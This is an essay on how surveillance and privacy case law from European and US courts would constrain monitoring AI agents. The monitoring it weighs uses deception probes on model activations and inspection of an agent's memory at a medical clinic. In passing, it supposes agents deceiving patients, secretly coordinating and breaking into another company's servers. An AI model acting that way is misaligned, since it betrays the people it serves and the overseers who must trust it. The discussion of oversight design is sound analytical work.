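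Deleting the data sooner does not necessarily make retention lawful. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court rejected a German law that required companies to keep location data for only four weeks and other traffic data for ten. The Court reasoned that data from even a short period could reveal a great deal about someone's life.

In an earlier case, *Schrems* (2015), the Court set a firmer limit. It held that a law giving public authorities generalised access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. Article 52(1) of the Charter protects that essence, so no security benefit could justify such a law. Giving the AI Office a standing real-time feed of every agent's emails would probably breach this limit, but giving it a feed of error rates clearly would not.

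### Wider retention in exchange for separation

The Court was more permissive in a case about illegal file-sharing. Copyright holders in France collect the IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, of people who share films and music illegally. They pass these to a public authority, then called Hadopi, which gets the subscribers' names from internet providers and sends the subscribers warnings. If the sharing continues, the authority can refer them to a prosecutor.

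In 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed general retention of IP addresses only to fight serious crime, prevent serious threats to public security and protect national security. *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024) extended this to crime in general. All the judges heard the case together, which is rare, according to EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025). The main condition, according to the Court's press release, *Combating criminal offences and interference with fundamental rights* (2024), is that the retained data must not allow precise conclusions about anyone's private life.

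To meet that condition, providers must keep IP addresses, names and other communications data strictly apart. They may link a name to an IP address only through a secure process that preserves this separation, and an outside authority must check the arrangement regularly. Officials who receive a name may use it to identify a suspect, but Mondaq notes that they may not use the data to track that person's activity online.

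Because this access reveals so little, the Court did not require prior review each time. It did require prior review when the same person kept reappearing and the procedure moved towards its third stage. By then, officials could connect a name with the titles of several films or books, which might reveal something about the person's politics or sex life. A fully automated system could not do the review. An independent body also had to test regularly how reliably the whole system detected infringements.

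La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) calls the judgment a major U-turn. The group, which brought the case, objects that police can now get mass, automated access for petty purposes without prior review. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes the judgment more mildly, as a partial departure from the Court's strict approach. The group is right that the Court lowered the threshold, but the third stage does require prior review.

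A developer could use this design for agents. It could keep probe scores in one system under random session numbers, the text of the sessions in another, and the list matching session numbers to clinics in a third. An engineer who saw a deception score of 0.97 for session 4471 would learn nothing about the patient. To read the text, the engineer would have to file a recorded request, and repeated requests about one clinic would need approval from outside the engineering team. The separation would achieve little if the same engineers could search all three systems, so the Court's insistence on outside checks matters.

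### Screening every air passenger

*Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerned an EU directive that requires airlines to send booking records to national authorities. Computers check every passenger's booking record against police databases and against criteria that officials set in advance. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five out of six people the system flagged were false matches.

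The EU Court of Justice still found the system suitable, because it had identified some passengers who posed a risk. But the court held that this suitability depended essentially on human review of each match. Staff need clear and objective rules for the review, must keep records of it, and must follow the human reviewer's result if it conflicts with the computer's. The criteria must also take account of facts that point to a passenger's innocence. For a deception probe, such a fact might be the clinic's instruction to its agent to keep a patient's diagnosis from callers, since following it could look like concealment.

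The Court interpreted "pre-determined" criteria in the directive as ruling out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight they give them, without human intervention or review. It feared that the reviewer would be unable to work out why such a system had flagged a passenger, who would then struggle to challenge the result in court.

Most probes would pass this test as it is worded, because a developer usually trains a probe once and its criteria are then fixed. The ban would apply to a probe that retrained itself every night on the latest alerts, unless a person approved each new version. But the Court's underlying worry applies to both kinds. A score of 0.97 doesn't show why the probe flagged a session, so the reviewer has to read the session and form a fresh opinion.

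The directive had also allowed authorities to keep every passenger's data for five years. The Court held that after the first six months they may keep it only for passengers whom objective evidence connects with a risk of terrorism or serious crime. A similar rule for AI agents would let a developer keep data from ordinary sessions briefly, in case a fault was discovered later, and data from flagged sessions for longer.

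### Four stages of growing intrusion

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies the Convention, has been readier to allow bulk monitoring. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that British intelligence was tapping internet cables, journalists and campaign groups brought a case that led to its judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021).

The judges divided bulk interception into four stages. The agency first intercepts communications and stores them briefly. Computers then search them using selectors, such as an email address or a technical pattern. Next, analysts examine what the computers have selected. Finally, the agency keeps and uses the results, and may share them.

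Article 8 of the Convention applies at every stage of interception, but the intrusion grows from one stage to the next. The judges did not regard the first stage, in which an agency intercepts messages and immediately discards most of them, as a particularly significant interference. Because later stages intrude more, they asked for "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, the agency must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, and independent supervisors must be able to review what it did.

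States have wide discretion over what kind of interception regime they need but less over its safeguards, which the judges assess against eight criteria (Milford, 2021). The British system had three fundamental deficiencies. A government minister authorised the interception instead of someone independent. The applications did not describe the categories of selectors that analysts would use. Staff could also search for a particular person's messages without prior internal approval.

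One of the judges, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, warned in a separate opinion that the judgment would open the gates to an electronic Big Brother in Europe. He had a point, because a state that follows the correct procedure may intercept the messages of enormous numbers of innocent people. The EU Court of Justice, by contrast, first asks whether the threat is serious enough to justify monitoring everyone. The two courts have since moved somewhat closer together. In February 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Strasbourg court ruled within two days of each other that Russia and Slovenia had violated Article 8 in cases about stored communications.

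### Weakening encryption for everyone

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) shows how a request about a few suspects can affect everyone. According to Fieldfisher, Russian law required messaging services to keep records of communications for 12 months and their content for six, along with whatever was needed to decrypt them. In 2017 the security service demanded that Telegram help it decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects who were using end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Telegram replied that it could not comply without weakening encryption for all its users.

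Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, won his case against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights. The judges accepted that creating a way to read a few users' encrypted chats would in practice make everyone's chats readable, and that criminals could exploit it too. They held that the duty to decrypt was disproportionate, noting that investigators had other methods. Verfassungsblog's *No Backdoor for Mass Surveillance* (2024) interprets the ruling as a message to other European governments considering similar powers.

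Most agents are different because their developers already process the emails in readable form, so a probe need not break any encryption. But *Podchasov* would matter for an agent that runs inside a secure enclave, where even the machine's owner cannot read the data. If a regulator ordered the developer to provide the activations from one suspect session, and the developer could obtain them only by adding an opening to every clinic's enclave, the ruling would be a strong argument against the order. A probe inside the enclave that released only a score would be easier to defend, provided that nobody could secretly replace it with a program that copied the text.

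### Location sweeps in the United States

American courts approach bulk monitoring through the Fourth Amendment. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained Timothy Carpenter's phone-location records without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that he had a privacy interest in the records even though his phone company held them, because they gave a detailed picture of his life and he could hardly avoid generating them. It also worried that police could look back at the movements of anyone with a phone, including people whom nobody had suspected at the time.

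*Chatrie*, the 2026 case about Google's location records, involved a search for an unknown suspect, so it resembles bulk monitoring more closely. Police drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around a bank. Google gave them an hour of location data, without names, on 19 phones, then two hours of data on nine of those phones, and finally the names of three users. The data on the nine phones extended beyond the circle and showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

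The U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this was a search. It rejected the government's argument that two hours of movements reveal too little to count. Whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds, so an officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house. EFF, a digital rights group, expects the reasoning to apply to other data that people keep in apps.

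The Court left the warrant's validity to the lower court. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have gone further, objecting that the warrant let officers choose whose data to examine more closely without returning to a magistrate. The officers initially wanted the additional data and account details for all 19 phones, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Her objection resembles the approach of the Strasbourg judges, who do not treat approval at the start as settling what happens at later stages.

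Google has since moved these records onto users' own devices and says it can no longer answer such warrants. A developer could store agent memory the same way. That would protect patients from broad demands but also prevent the developer from examining the memory after an incident.

An American court might still decide that a deception probe is not a search. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that police did not search a lawfully stopped car by walking a drug-detection dog around it, because the dog could reveal only illegal drugs, which nobody has a right to keep private. A government lawyer could argue that a deception probe reveals only misconduct by a machine, which has no privacy to lose. That argument is reasonable for the probe's score, but it does not cover an official who then opens the patient's email to find out why the score was high.

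### Collection, selection and examination by probe

The Strasbourg stages fit an always-on probe fairly well. The table shows what each stage would involve at the clinic and what the European surveillance cases would require if they applied.

| Stage | At the clinic | What the cases would require |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The probe reads activations as the model processes each email | An independent body authorises the monitoring in advance |
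| Selection | Software flags sessions with scores above a threshold | The authorisation names the property the probe measures, and someone tests its reliability regularly |
| Examination | A person reads a flagged session | Clear rules, a written record and a fresh human judgment |
| Use | The developer stores the text, trains on it or sends it to a regulator | Limits on storage and sharing, with independent review afterwards |

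The first stage can be called collection even if the developer discards the activations at once and keeps only a score. Germany's Constitutional Court has twice considered almost the same question, in cases about police cameras that photograph number plates, compare them with a list of wanted cars and immediately delete those that do not match. In 2008 the court held that the deleted plates involved no interference with anyone's rights. In 2018 it reversed that position, because the police deliberately subject every driver to the check and let people continue unhindered only if they pass.

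That reasoning only partly applies here. The police are checking the drivers themselves, but the probe is checking the agent and scans a patient's email only because the agent has to read it. The German court has also said that there is no interference when a system picks up someone's data by accident and deletes it without a trace. But a developer that runs a probe on every session knows that it will scan patients' emails. It seems best to treat the scan as a slight interference that needs a basis and some supervision, much as the Strasbourg judges treated interception followed by immediate deletion.

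Storing more than the score changes the assessment. If the developer records complete activations, anyone with the weights may be able to reconstruct the email, as Nikolaou and colleagues showed. If the developer keeps every session's text to replay the few the probe flags, it is retaining everyone's correspondence. The retention cases would then be a closer comparison than the number-plate case, and they concerned records without any content.

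At the selection stage, the need for separate approval depends on what the software looks for. A deception threshold applies to every session in the same way and does not name anyone. The patient's name would be what the Strasbourg court calls a strong selector, so searching all sessions for it would need separate approval beforehand. Lowering the threshold for one clinic would also need such approval, because staff there would be monitored more closely than everyone else.

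Selection is harder to distinguish from examination when another AI model reviews the flagged transcripts, as developers increasingly arrange because people could not read them all. The EU Court of Justice requires non-automated review, so a second model cannot provide that safeguard. Whether the model intrudes as much as a human reader depends on what it reports. A model that returns only "false alarm" adds little intrusion beyond the selection stage. If it reports that the agent withheld a patient's depression from her mother, anyone who reads the report learns about the depression, so the developer should treat the review as an examination.

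### A company scans, and the law may not reach it

All these rules limit states, so they do not directly restrict a developer that decides to run probes on its own agents. European data protection law still applies, but it does not require the developer to get a judge's approval or show a threat to national security.

This changes if the state orders the scanning. The phone companies in the retention cases were also private, and the EU Court of Justice applied the Charter to the laws that made them keep records. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), it ruled that a Belgian court could not order an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music. The filter would have monitored every customer indefinitely at the provider's expense, and the Court based its objection on the rights of both the provider and its customers.

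Some monitoring is neither ordered nor freely chosen. The AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks does not specify probes, but a developer might introduce them because it expects the Commission to ask why it has not. The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railways to test some employees for drugs and alcohol and permitted other tests. The Court applied the Fourth Amendment to both, including the optional tests because the government had strongly encouraged them.

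*Skinner* also helps supporters of monitoring. The Court upheld the tests without requiring a warrant or suspicion of any particular employee because they were meant to prevent accidents, not to prosecute people. A government that wanted probes on agents controlling trains or medical equipment could rely on the same reasoning, though less easily if the alerts went to the police.

It makes little difference to the patient whether a statute requires the probe or the developer runs it voluntarily, since the same engineer may read the same email either way. A developer that runs probes voluntarily could therefore reasonably adopt the main safeguards from the surveillance cases, especially outside approval and regular accuracy tests, even where no court would impose them.

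### Did the people in the emails choose to be monitored?

Developers can also argue that nobody has to use their agents. Judge Stein gave weight to a similar point when he found that ChatGPT users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI. In *Chatrie*, decided almost six months later, the Supreme Court was more sceptical of such choices. The government had argued that location tracking was optional. The Court replied that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on without explaining how precise it was, and that almost everything people do on a phone requires some opt-in. People do not give up their privacy against the government just by using their phones normally.

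*Chatrie* concerned police access and would not have bound Stein in a civil lawsuit, but its reasoning is more realistic about how people use technology. The European retention cases support this reasoning, since the EU Court of Justice did not treat customers' choice of phone company as consent to state access.

The clinic has a better claim to have chosen the monitoring. It signed a contract, could have asked about monitoring first, and might prefer a developer that runs probes. It could also tell patients about the monitoring on its website, much as the EU Court of Justice requires authorities to publish general information about automated analysis. Even with such a notice, patients would not be consenting to the monitoring by emailing the clinic.

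### The agent is the suspect

The largest difference is whom the monitoring is meant to catch. Airline screening looks for dangerous passengers, and a false match can lead to questions at the border. A deception probe looks for a dishonest agent, so a false alarm may lead the developer to suspend or retrain the agent, and the patient may never be affected. She may even benefit from the probe if it stops the agent from sending her medication details to the wrong person.

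Patients who know that software is checking the clinic's agent for lies have less reason to censor themselves than patients who believe it is checking them. This weakens one of the main objections to bulk surveillance, that people behave differently when they feel watched. It is also a reason to allow probes for aims well short of national security, as the EU Court of Justice did for IP addresses, provided that the scores reveal nothing precise about the people in the emails.

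But it also complicates one of the safeguards, human review. A border official who reviews a false match protects the passenger from a computer's mistake, whereas an engineer who reviews a false alarm about an agent exposes the emails of a patient whom nobody accused of anything. If most alerts are false, most of the people whose emails the engineer reads will have had honest agents. Human review is still necessary before the developer acts on an alert, but the developer cannot present it as purely a gain for privacy. The reviewer should start with the action log or a version of the session without names, and open the full text only if that does not resolve the alert.

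Alerts may also affect some patients more than others. A crude deception probe might mistake discretion for dishonesty when an agent properly withholds a diagnosis from a caller. Engineers would then read a disproportionate number of sessions about psychiatric treatment, abortion or family conflict. Nobody seems to have tested this, although a developer could do so on invented emails before monitoring real ones.

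Finally, the developer can change the target without rebuilding the system. The equipment that measures deception by the agent can also run one of Holmov and colleagues' probes for a user's political orientation or emotional state. OpenAI already looked for dangerous users when it banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in 2025, and it was criticised after the shooting for not alerting the police. A probe that looks for dangerous users would be much closer to the airline screening and the French algorithms, and the case for relaxing their limits would disappear, even though the pressure to search for such people with every available tool is understandable. Whoever authorises the monitoring should therefore approve each probe separately, including who may see its alerts.

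## What limits have courts set on searching one device or one company in depth?

Once an alert points to one clinic's agent, an investigator may want to read everything that agent holds. This would affect far fewer people than scanning every session, but would expose much more about each of them. An agent's memory has features of both personal devices and company files, and courts have dealt with searches of each. They strongly protect personal devices, such as laptops and phones, because a device can reveal a person's whole life. They let regulators search more of a company's files, provided that someone filters out the private papers.

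### A right to a confidential computer

In December 2006, the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia allowed its domestic intelligence agency to secretly break into computers. Its officers could exploit a security flaw or install spyware, then copy stored files and watch what the owner did. A journalist, a member of a left-wing party and several lawyers complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which struck the power down in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 27 February 2008*.

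The judges first considered whether existing rights covered the intrusion, and found that none fully did. The secrecy of telecommunications protects a message in transit, but not after it has reached the recipient's computer. The inviolability of the home protects rooms, but a laptop may be outside the home. The right to informational self-determination, which lets people decide how others use their personal data, came closest, but the judges thought it did not fully protect against someone who enters a computer and obtains a huge amount of revealing data at once.

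They therefore recognised a new right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. It applies to systems that can hold so much personal data, of so many kinds, that someone with access could gain insight into essential parts of a person's life or even obtain a full profile of their personality. The judges mentioned personal computers, phones with many functions and "electronic assistants". In 2008 that last term meant pocket organisers, but the description also fits an AI agent with access to a person's mail, calendar and files.

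The right covers a computer's working memory as well as its stored files. The judges thought short-lived data, such as a browser's cache, could be especially revealing. An investigator could therefore hardly argue that activations fall outside the right just because the software discards them almost immediately. The judges also noted that computers generate data about their users that the users never chose to store. Many of an agent's notes are of this kind.

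Integrity adds protection against tampering. An intruder interferes with the right by gaining the ability to use a system, even without reading any files, because that access makes spying possible. If the police made a developer install a hidden probe in the assistant on a suspect's phone, they would probably interfere with the right even if the probe never raised an alert.

However, the right protects only people who regard the system as their own and can reasonably expect to control it, alone or with other authorised users. It therefore does not cover the clinic's patient, who does not control the clinic's agent.

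### Specific danger and the core of private life

The intelligence agency's power passed the first three steps of the proportionality test. Its aim was legitimate, spyware would help, and the legislature could assume that nothing less intrusive would work equally well. The power failed at the balancing step because the surveillance could last a long time, could bypass the owner's encryption, and covered everyone who communicated with the target. Because it was secret, the people affected could not go to court to stop it.

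The Federal Constitutional Court allowed such access only if facts indicate a specific danger to an exceptionally important interest. These interests are life, physical safety, liberty, and public goods on which the state or human existence depends, such as vital infrastructure. Assumptions and general experience are not enough. The danger must normally concern an individual case, be likely to cause harm in the foreseeable future, and come from identifiable people. Officers may act somewhat earlier if the facts already show what kind of incident is coming and who is involved.

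The first part of this standard requires more than a general worry that agents may deceive people. Evidence that an agent was altering patients' insulin doses would satisfy it. The requirement of identifiable people fits less well, because the danger might come from the agent itself. A sensible equivalent would be to require identifying the particular agent or model version.

A judge must normally approve the access in advance. The legislature may give this task to another body only if that body is equally independent and neutral, and it must also give reasons for its decision. In an emergency, the review can take place after the search.

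Officers may not use material from the core of private life, even with a judge's approval. This core includes feelings, reflections and highly personal experiences, such as those someone might write in a diary. The court bases this protection on human dignity and treats it as absolute, so judges do not weigh it against the public interest.

The court accepted that software copying a hard disk often cannot recognise a diary, so it protected intimate material in two stages. Investigators must first avoid collecting such material as far as technology and the investigation allow. They must then check what they have collected, delete any intimate material without delay, and neither use it nor pass it on. Suspects cannot defeat a search by deliberately mixing intimate remarks with plans for a crime.

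The patient's complaint about morning drowsiness probably lies outside the core, but another patient's email about wanting to die could well fall inside it. An AI model could now set such emails aside before anyone read them, which was much harder in 2008. But the agent may have reduced the email to a note reading "low mood, keep messages short", and a filter that looks for diary-like writing could miss it, although the note reveals much the same thing.

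### State spyware in 2025

The 2008 case concerned preventing danger, while the Federal Constitutional Court's *Trojaner II* (2025) concerned a 2017 law that let the police use spyware to investigate crimes. It covered three measures.

| Measure | What the police obtain | The court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Interception on the device | Current communications, before encryption or after decryption | Allowed only for especially serious offences |
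| Extended interception | Stored communications that the police could have intercepted in transit | Allowed only for especially serious offences |
| Remote search | Any data on the system, including data the user adds later | Proportionate, but the law had a formal flaw |

An offence always counts as especially serious if its maximum sentence exceeds five years. An offence with a maximum of exactly five years can also count, depending on the interest the law protects, how the offence is committed and what its consequences are. An offence with a maximum of three years or less never counts, so the court annulled the parts of the law that allowed interception for such offences. The law on remote searches was formally flawed because it did not name the secrecy of telecommunications as a right it restricted. Those searches can continue until the legislature replaces the law.

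In 2016 the court had taken a milder view of interception on the device. It now called such interception a very serious interference, because almost every part of life produces online traffic, including banking, health services and fitness trackers. If a phone backs itself up to the cloud during the interception, the police may receive everything stored on it. An agent could have a similar effect, because old notes and emails become current traffic each time it sends them from the phone to the developer's model. The police could then read much of the agent's memory without an order for a remote search.

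In discussing remote searches, the court also remarked that the law lets the police collect data from a device, and that this wording suggests they may not use the device to produce new data, for example by switching on its camera. This matters for agents because they can produce new information much more easily than a camera can. An order that lets the police read an agent's memory should not let them tell the agent to go through its owner's mailbox and describe her state of mind.

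The right does not protect people whose messages the police read only because those people were in contact with the target. The secrecy of telecommunications still protects them, and the measure is more serious because it affects them. The patient's brother has even less protection because he sent none of the messages. A court weighing the measure would mainly count him as one more person exposed.

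On the same day, the court rejected a challenge by Digitalcourage, a privacy group, to North Rhine-Westphalia's police law. heise online's *Constitutional Court* reports that the state's police may use spyware to prevent serious crimes such as terrorism where there is a concrete danger. According to heise online's *State Trojans*, the civil rights group GFF is challenging a 2021 reform before the European Court of Human Rights because it let all 19 German intelligence agencies use spyware with hardly any significant conditions.

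### Searching a seized phone

People usually know when the police have taken their phone, so phone searches lack some of the secrecy that troubled the German judges. *Riley v. California* (2014) began when San Diego police stopped David Riley for expired registration tags and found guns in his car. They searched his phone without a warrant and found material linking him to a gang and an earlier shooting. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested.

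American police may normally search what an arrested person is carrying without a warrant, to protect themselves and to prevent the person from destroying evidence. The Supreme Court found that neither reason justified searching a phone's data. Data cannot injure an officer, and the police can prevent remote deletion by switching the phone off or putting it in a bag that blocks signals. They may still search a phone without a warrant in an emergency.

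The Court also considered files that a phone displays but stores elsewhere. It compared searching them to finding a key in a suspect's pocket and using it to search his house. The comparison suits agents well, since an agent with a small memory may have access to a mailbox, a bank account and a company's shared files. An order to inspect the memory should therefore require investigators to disconnect the agent from these accounts and files first, unless the order covers them too.

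The EU Court of Justice considered police attempts to access a phone in *Bezirkshauptmannschaft Landeck* (2024). Austrian customs officers found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel addressed to a man. The police seized his phone and tried to unlock it without permission from a court or prosecutor. They failed, and he learned about the attempts only when he challenged the seizure in court. The offence carried a maximum sentence of one year.

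The Court held that EU data protection rules for the police applied even to the failed attempts. It accepted that access to a whole phone can be a particularly serious interference, but refused to limit access to cases of serious crime because that would leave too many other offences unpunished. It required national law to define the relevant factors precisely enough, including the kinds of offence for which the police may search a phone. As with retained phone records, the police need prior review except in justified emergencies. Once it will no longer endanger the investigation, they must also tell the person why the search was approved.

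The three courts treat the seriousness of the offence differently. *Riley* sets no minimum, so an American judge can issue a warrant for a minor crime if there is probable cause. In *Landeck*, seriousness is one factor the reviewer weighs. The German court sets a minimum for spyware. A higher threshold for secret access makes sense, because the person cannot object until it is too late. For agents, this suggests that a minor fault could justify a narrow, open inspection but not a secret one.

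### Three managers' documents

Companies also have rights to privacy, but courts let regulators demand a great deal from them. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), tax inspectors wanted a copy of a server that several companies shared and that also held employees' private correspondence. The European Court of Human Rights allowed the copying. It gave the state more latitude because the state was investigating companies rather than individuals, and it noted that the companies had received notice and could be present when the inspectors examined the copy.

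The EU's General Court considered a narrower demand in *Meta Platforms Ireland v. Commission* (T-451/20, 2023). According to Alessi (2026), the case began after the British Parliament published leaked documents about Facebook's use of data, and after complaints about Facebook Marketplace. In March 2019, the Commission's competition department asked for internal documents by category. The company, now called Meta, sent only a handful, far fewer than the Commission had expected.

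After further requests, the Commission changed its method in 2020. The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023) reports that the Commission demanded every document containing certain phrases that three managers had handled, and threatened to fine Meta €8 million a day. Requests by category had let Meta decide which documents were relevant. Search terms removed that choice, but they also caught private documents, since a phrase about a business threat can appear in an email about a divorce.

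Meta went to court. On 29 October 2020, as CDE Almería, a European documentation centre, recounts, the General Court's president suspended the demand until the Commission had a procedure for certain private documents. These were documents that had no link to Meta's business and also contained sensitive personal data. The virtual data room works as follows:

1. Meta separates these documents from the other search results and sends them to the Commission on a separate electronic medium.
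2. The Commission places them in a data room that only a few members of the investigating team may enter.
3. Those officials examine the documents in the presence of Meta's lawyers, who can attend remotely.
4. The officials select the documents they consider relevant, and the lawyers can comment before any of them enters the case file.
5. If they still disagree about a document, Meta can ask a director in the competition department to decide.

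The room keeps irrelevant private documents out of the case file, where more people could read them. But the investigators still read them, and the person who settles disagreements works for the same department. An outside reviewer who removed private documents before the investigators saw them would protect employees better, but might not recognise an important document.

### Why Meta lost

Meta argued that the search terms were too broad and violated its employees' privacy. The General Court dismissed the case on 24 May 2023. It examined only the search terms to which Meta had specifically objected, and treated the others as necessary. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023), Meta had not shown that the request went beyond what was necessary or that the data room gave sensitive data too little protection.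 This approach puts a heavy burden on the company, which has to contest individual search terms rather than the size of the whole request.

On privacy, the judges applied the conditions in Article 52(1) of the Charter. They found that the data room procedure went no further than the Commission's investigation required, and that its disadvantages were not disproportionate to the aim. PwC's *General Court to dismiss action by Meta Platforms against Commission’s request* reports that the judges also found that the requirement of "suitable and specific measures" for sensitive data was met.

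If the Commission used its powers under the AI Act to read the clinic's emails, the patient could argue that the Act's access rules lack protections such as the data room. The Commission could reply that it can set one up case by case, as it did for Meta after the court's order.

Meta said it had handed over more than a million documents since 2019, according to Reuters. It also welcomed the data room, on the grounds that private papers such as employees' medical files are irrelevant to a competition investigation. The judgment comes from the EU's second-highest court and was open to appeal on points of law, so its reasoning carries less authority than *Landeck*'s.

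### Is an agent's memory more like a phone or a filing cabinet?

The case for treating an agent's memory like a phone is strongest for a personal assistant. Someone who uses one agent for her mail, shopping, health and finances gives it the quantity and variety of data that led the German judges to create a new right. An investigator would have to build a profile of her from the raw material on her phone, but the agent may already have written one. Reading the agent's memory once can also reveal as much as months of surveillance, because it contains notes the agent took over that whole period.

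The clinic's agent is more like a filing cabinet, because the clinic chose it, decides what it may do and uses it to run the business. Inspectors could already ask for a paper appointment book, and they should still be able to ask for it when it is stored in an agent's memory. Otherwise a company could hide misconduct by keeping the only record there.

The best test is who uses and controls the memory, and for what purpose. A personal assistant's memory should be protected like a phone, even if the developer stores it on its servers. A booking agent's memory should count as company records, even though it contains intimate facts. Some agents will fall in between. If the receptionist also uses the clinic's agent to write to her lawyer, that part of its memory deserves the stronger protection, much as a private letter doesn't become a business record just because she keeps it in an office drawer.

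German law may not follow this test completely, because the investigators' method also matters. *Trojaner II* applies the 2008 right when investigators use technical means to enter a system that someone uses as her own. If they instead order the developer to hand over a copy of the same memory, the right to informational self-determination is more likely to apply. The court says this right also covers large, revealing collections of data, but the right doesn't protect the system's integrity. The user could reasonably object that the police learn the same things about her either way.

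### Thresholds, filters and notice

| | If the memory is like a device | If the memory is like company files |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A suspected offence or danger serious enough for the depth and secrecy of the search | A suspected breach of the rules, and reason to think the records will help to prove it |
| Approval | A court or independent body, normally in advance | Usually the regulator itself, with a court reviewing the demand if the company objects |
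| Filtering | Avoid intimate material where possible and delete the rest | Search terms, with a data room for private documents |
| Notice | The owner learns of a secret search once this is safe | The company knows at once, but the people in its files may never hear |

The company threshold seems right for the clinic when the inspector is investigating the agent. A regulator with evidence that the agent sends messages to the wrong people should be able to see the relevant records without having to show a danger to life. But it should have to name the fault and the period, since a general interest in how the agent behaves would justify reading almost anything.

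But the company filter would protect the patient poorly. The *Meta* data room is only for documents that are both sensitive and unrelated to the business, such as an employee's medical file. The clinic's note "prefers afternoons, drowsy on new medication" is sensitive but is also a business record, so it would go straight into the case file. The filter for agents should depend on whether the investigation needs the information. An inspector studying misdirected messages needs the names of the sender and recipient, or codes in their place, but often wouldn't need to know about the medication.

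Search terms also work less well on an agent's memory. A search for the patient's name will miss a note that says only "her daughter can drive on Fridays". Searching by meaning would find more such notes but would also return more about other families. The clinic could run the first search and remove obviously irrelevant results, and an independent person could check a sample in case the clinic had hidden anything.

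Notice is harder to give. Meta learned of the demand immediately and could argue on its employees' behalf, while the clinic's patients would depend on the clinic to argue on theirs. The clinic already has its patients' addresses and should at least tell those whose notes an inspector has read, once this cannot harm the investigation. It could publish a general notice for relatives such as the brother.

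The company threshold should not apply if the police are investigating the patient through the clinic's agent. They would be looking for facts about her life, and could collect them from every agent she had ever written to without touching her phone. In *Trojaner II*, the German court said the police may search another person's system only if searching the suspect's own system is not enough and facts suggest the other system contains relevant information. Police who want the clinic's notes about the patient should have to meet a similar test and get independent approval first.

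## When does the gain in safety outweigh the exposure?

A developer may have good reason to read the patient's email, and every less intrusive method may be inadequate, but what it would learn may still not be worth the intrusion. Judges decide this at the balancing step. For AI agents, the outcome depends mostly on how many people an inspection exposes and how good the evidence of danger is. It is fairly easy to justify reading one agent's activations after a confirmed break-in, but not reading the activations of everyone's agents because of an untested theory, even if the theory predicts terrible harm.

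### Alexy's weight formula

Robert Alexy starts from a rule he calls the Law of Balancing. The more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, turns this rule into a formula. With p for privacy and s for safety, it reads

Wₚₛ = (Iₚ × Wₚ × Rₚ) / (Iₛ × Wₛ × Rₛ)

| Term | Meaning | Scale |
|---|---|---|
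| I (intensity) | How badly the inspection would harm privacy, or how badly safety would suffer without it | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
| W (abstract weight) | How important the principle is before anyone looks at the case | 1, 2 or 4 |
| R (reliability) | How well supported the factual assumptions are | Reliable 1, plausible ½, not evidently false ¼ |

The result, Wₚₛ, is the weight of privacy in this case. If it is above 1, privacy prevails and the inspection is disproportionate, and if it is below 1, the inspection may go ahead. If it is exactly 1, there is a stalemate, which Alexy treats as a matter of discretion, mainly for the legislature.

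The grades double because Alexy thinks a right's resistance grows faster than the interference with it. He also describes a finer, nine-grade scale from 1 to 256, on which imprisoning someone for life for dropping a cigar stub in the street gives liberty a weight of 256. The numbers stand for judgments, and a judge has to give reasons for each of them. Alexy doesn't claim that anyone can measure the weights.

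### Two inspections

Suppose a developer wants to read the activations from every user's sessions because of a theory that its agents are secretly coordinating. There is little evidence for the theory, though it is not obviously false. In another case, the developer wants to read one agent's activations after confirming that the agent broke into another company's servers. The values below are illustrative.

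| Term | All users, weak theory | One agent, confirmed break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Iₚ, harm to privacy | 4 | 2 |
| Wₚ, abstract weight of privacy | 2 | 2 |
| Rₚ, certainty of that harm | 1 | 1 |
| Iₛ, harm to safety without the inspection | 4 | 4 |
| Wₛ, abstract weight of safety | 4 | 4 |
| Rₛ, reliability of the safety case | ¼ | ½ |
| Weight of privacy | 8 / 4 = 2 | 4 / 8 = ½ |

Privacy prevails in the first case and safety in the second. The assigned values favour the developer, since safety gets the highest abstract weight and the highest intensity in both cases. Reliability is only ½ after the break-in because the developer has to show both that the danger is real and that reading the activations would help, and probes have so far been better at producing leads than at providing proof.

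The two cases differ in scope and in evidence, and neither difference alone would make the gain in safety outweigh the exposure. If the developer narrowed the first inspection to one agent but still had only the weak theory, the result would be 4 / 4, a stalemate. If the developer had better evidence but still inspected every agent, the result would be 8 / 8, also a stalemate.

The formula can also be used backwards, to work out what someone must believe to reach a given conclusion, so that opponents know which claim to dispute. Alexy does this with a German judgment that upheld the ban on cannabis. The court had called the legislature's assumptions about the drug's dangers merely maintainable, which is ½ on his scale. Even if those dangers were serious, the ban could be constitutional only if it interfered with liberty moderately at most. Likewise, a regulator who accepted the other values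 in the first column but approved the inspection would have to believe that reading everyone's activations is at most a moderate intrusion.

### How many innocent sessions for each harmful one?

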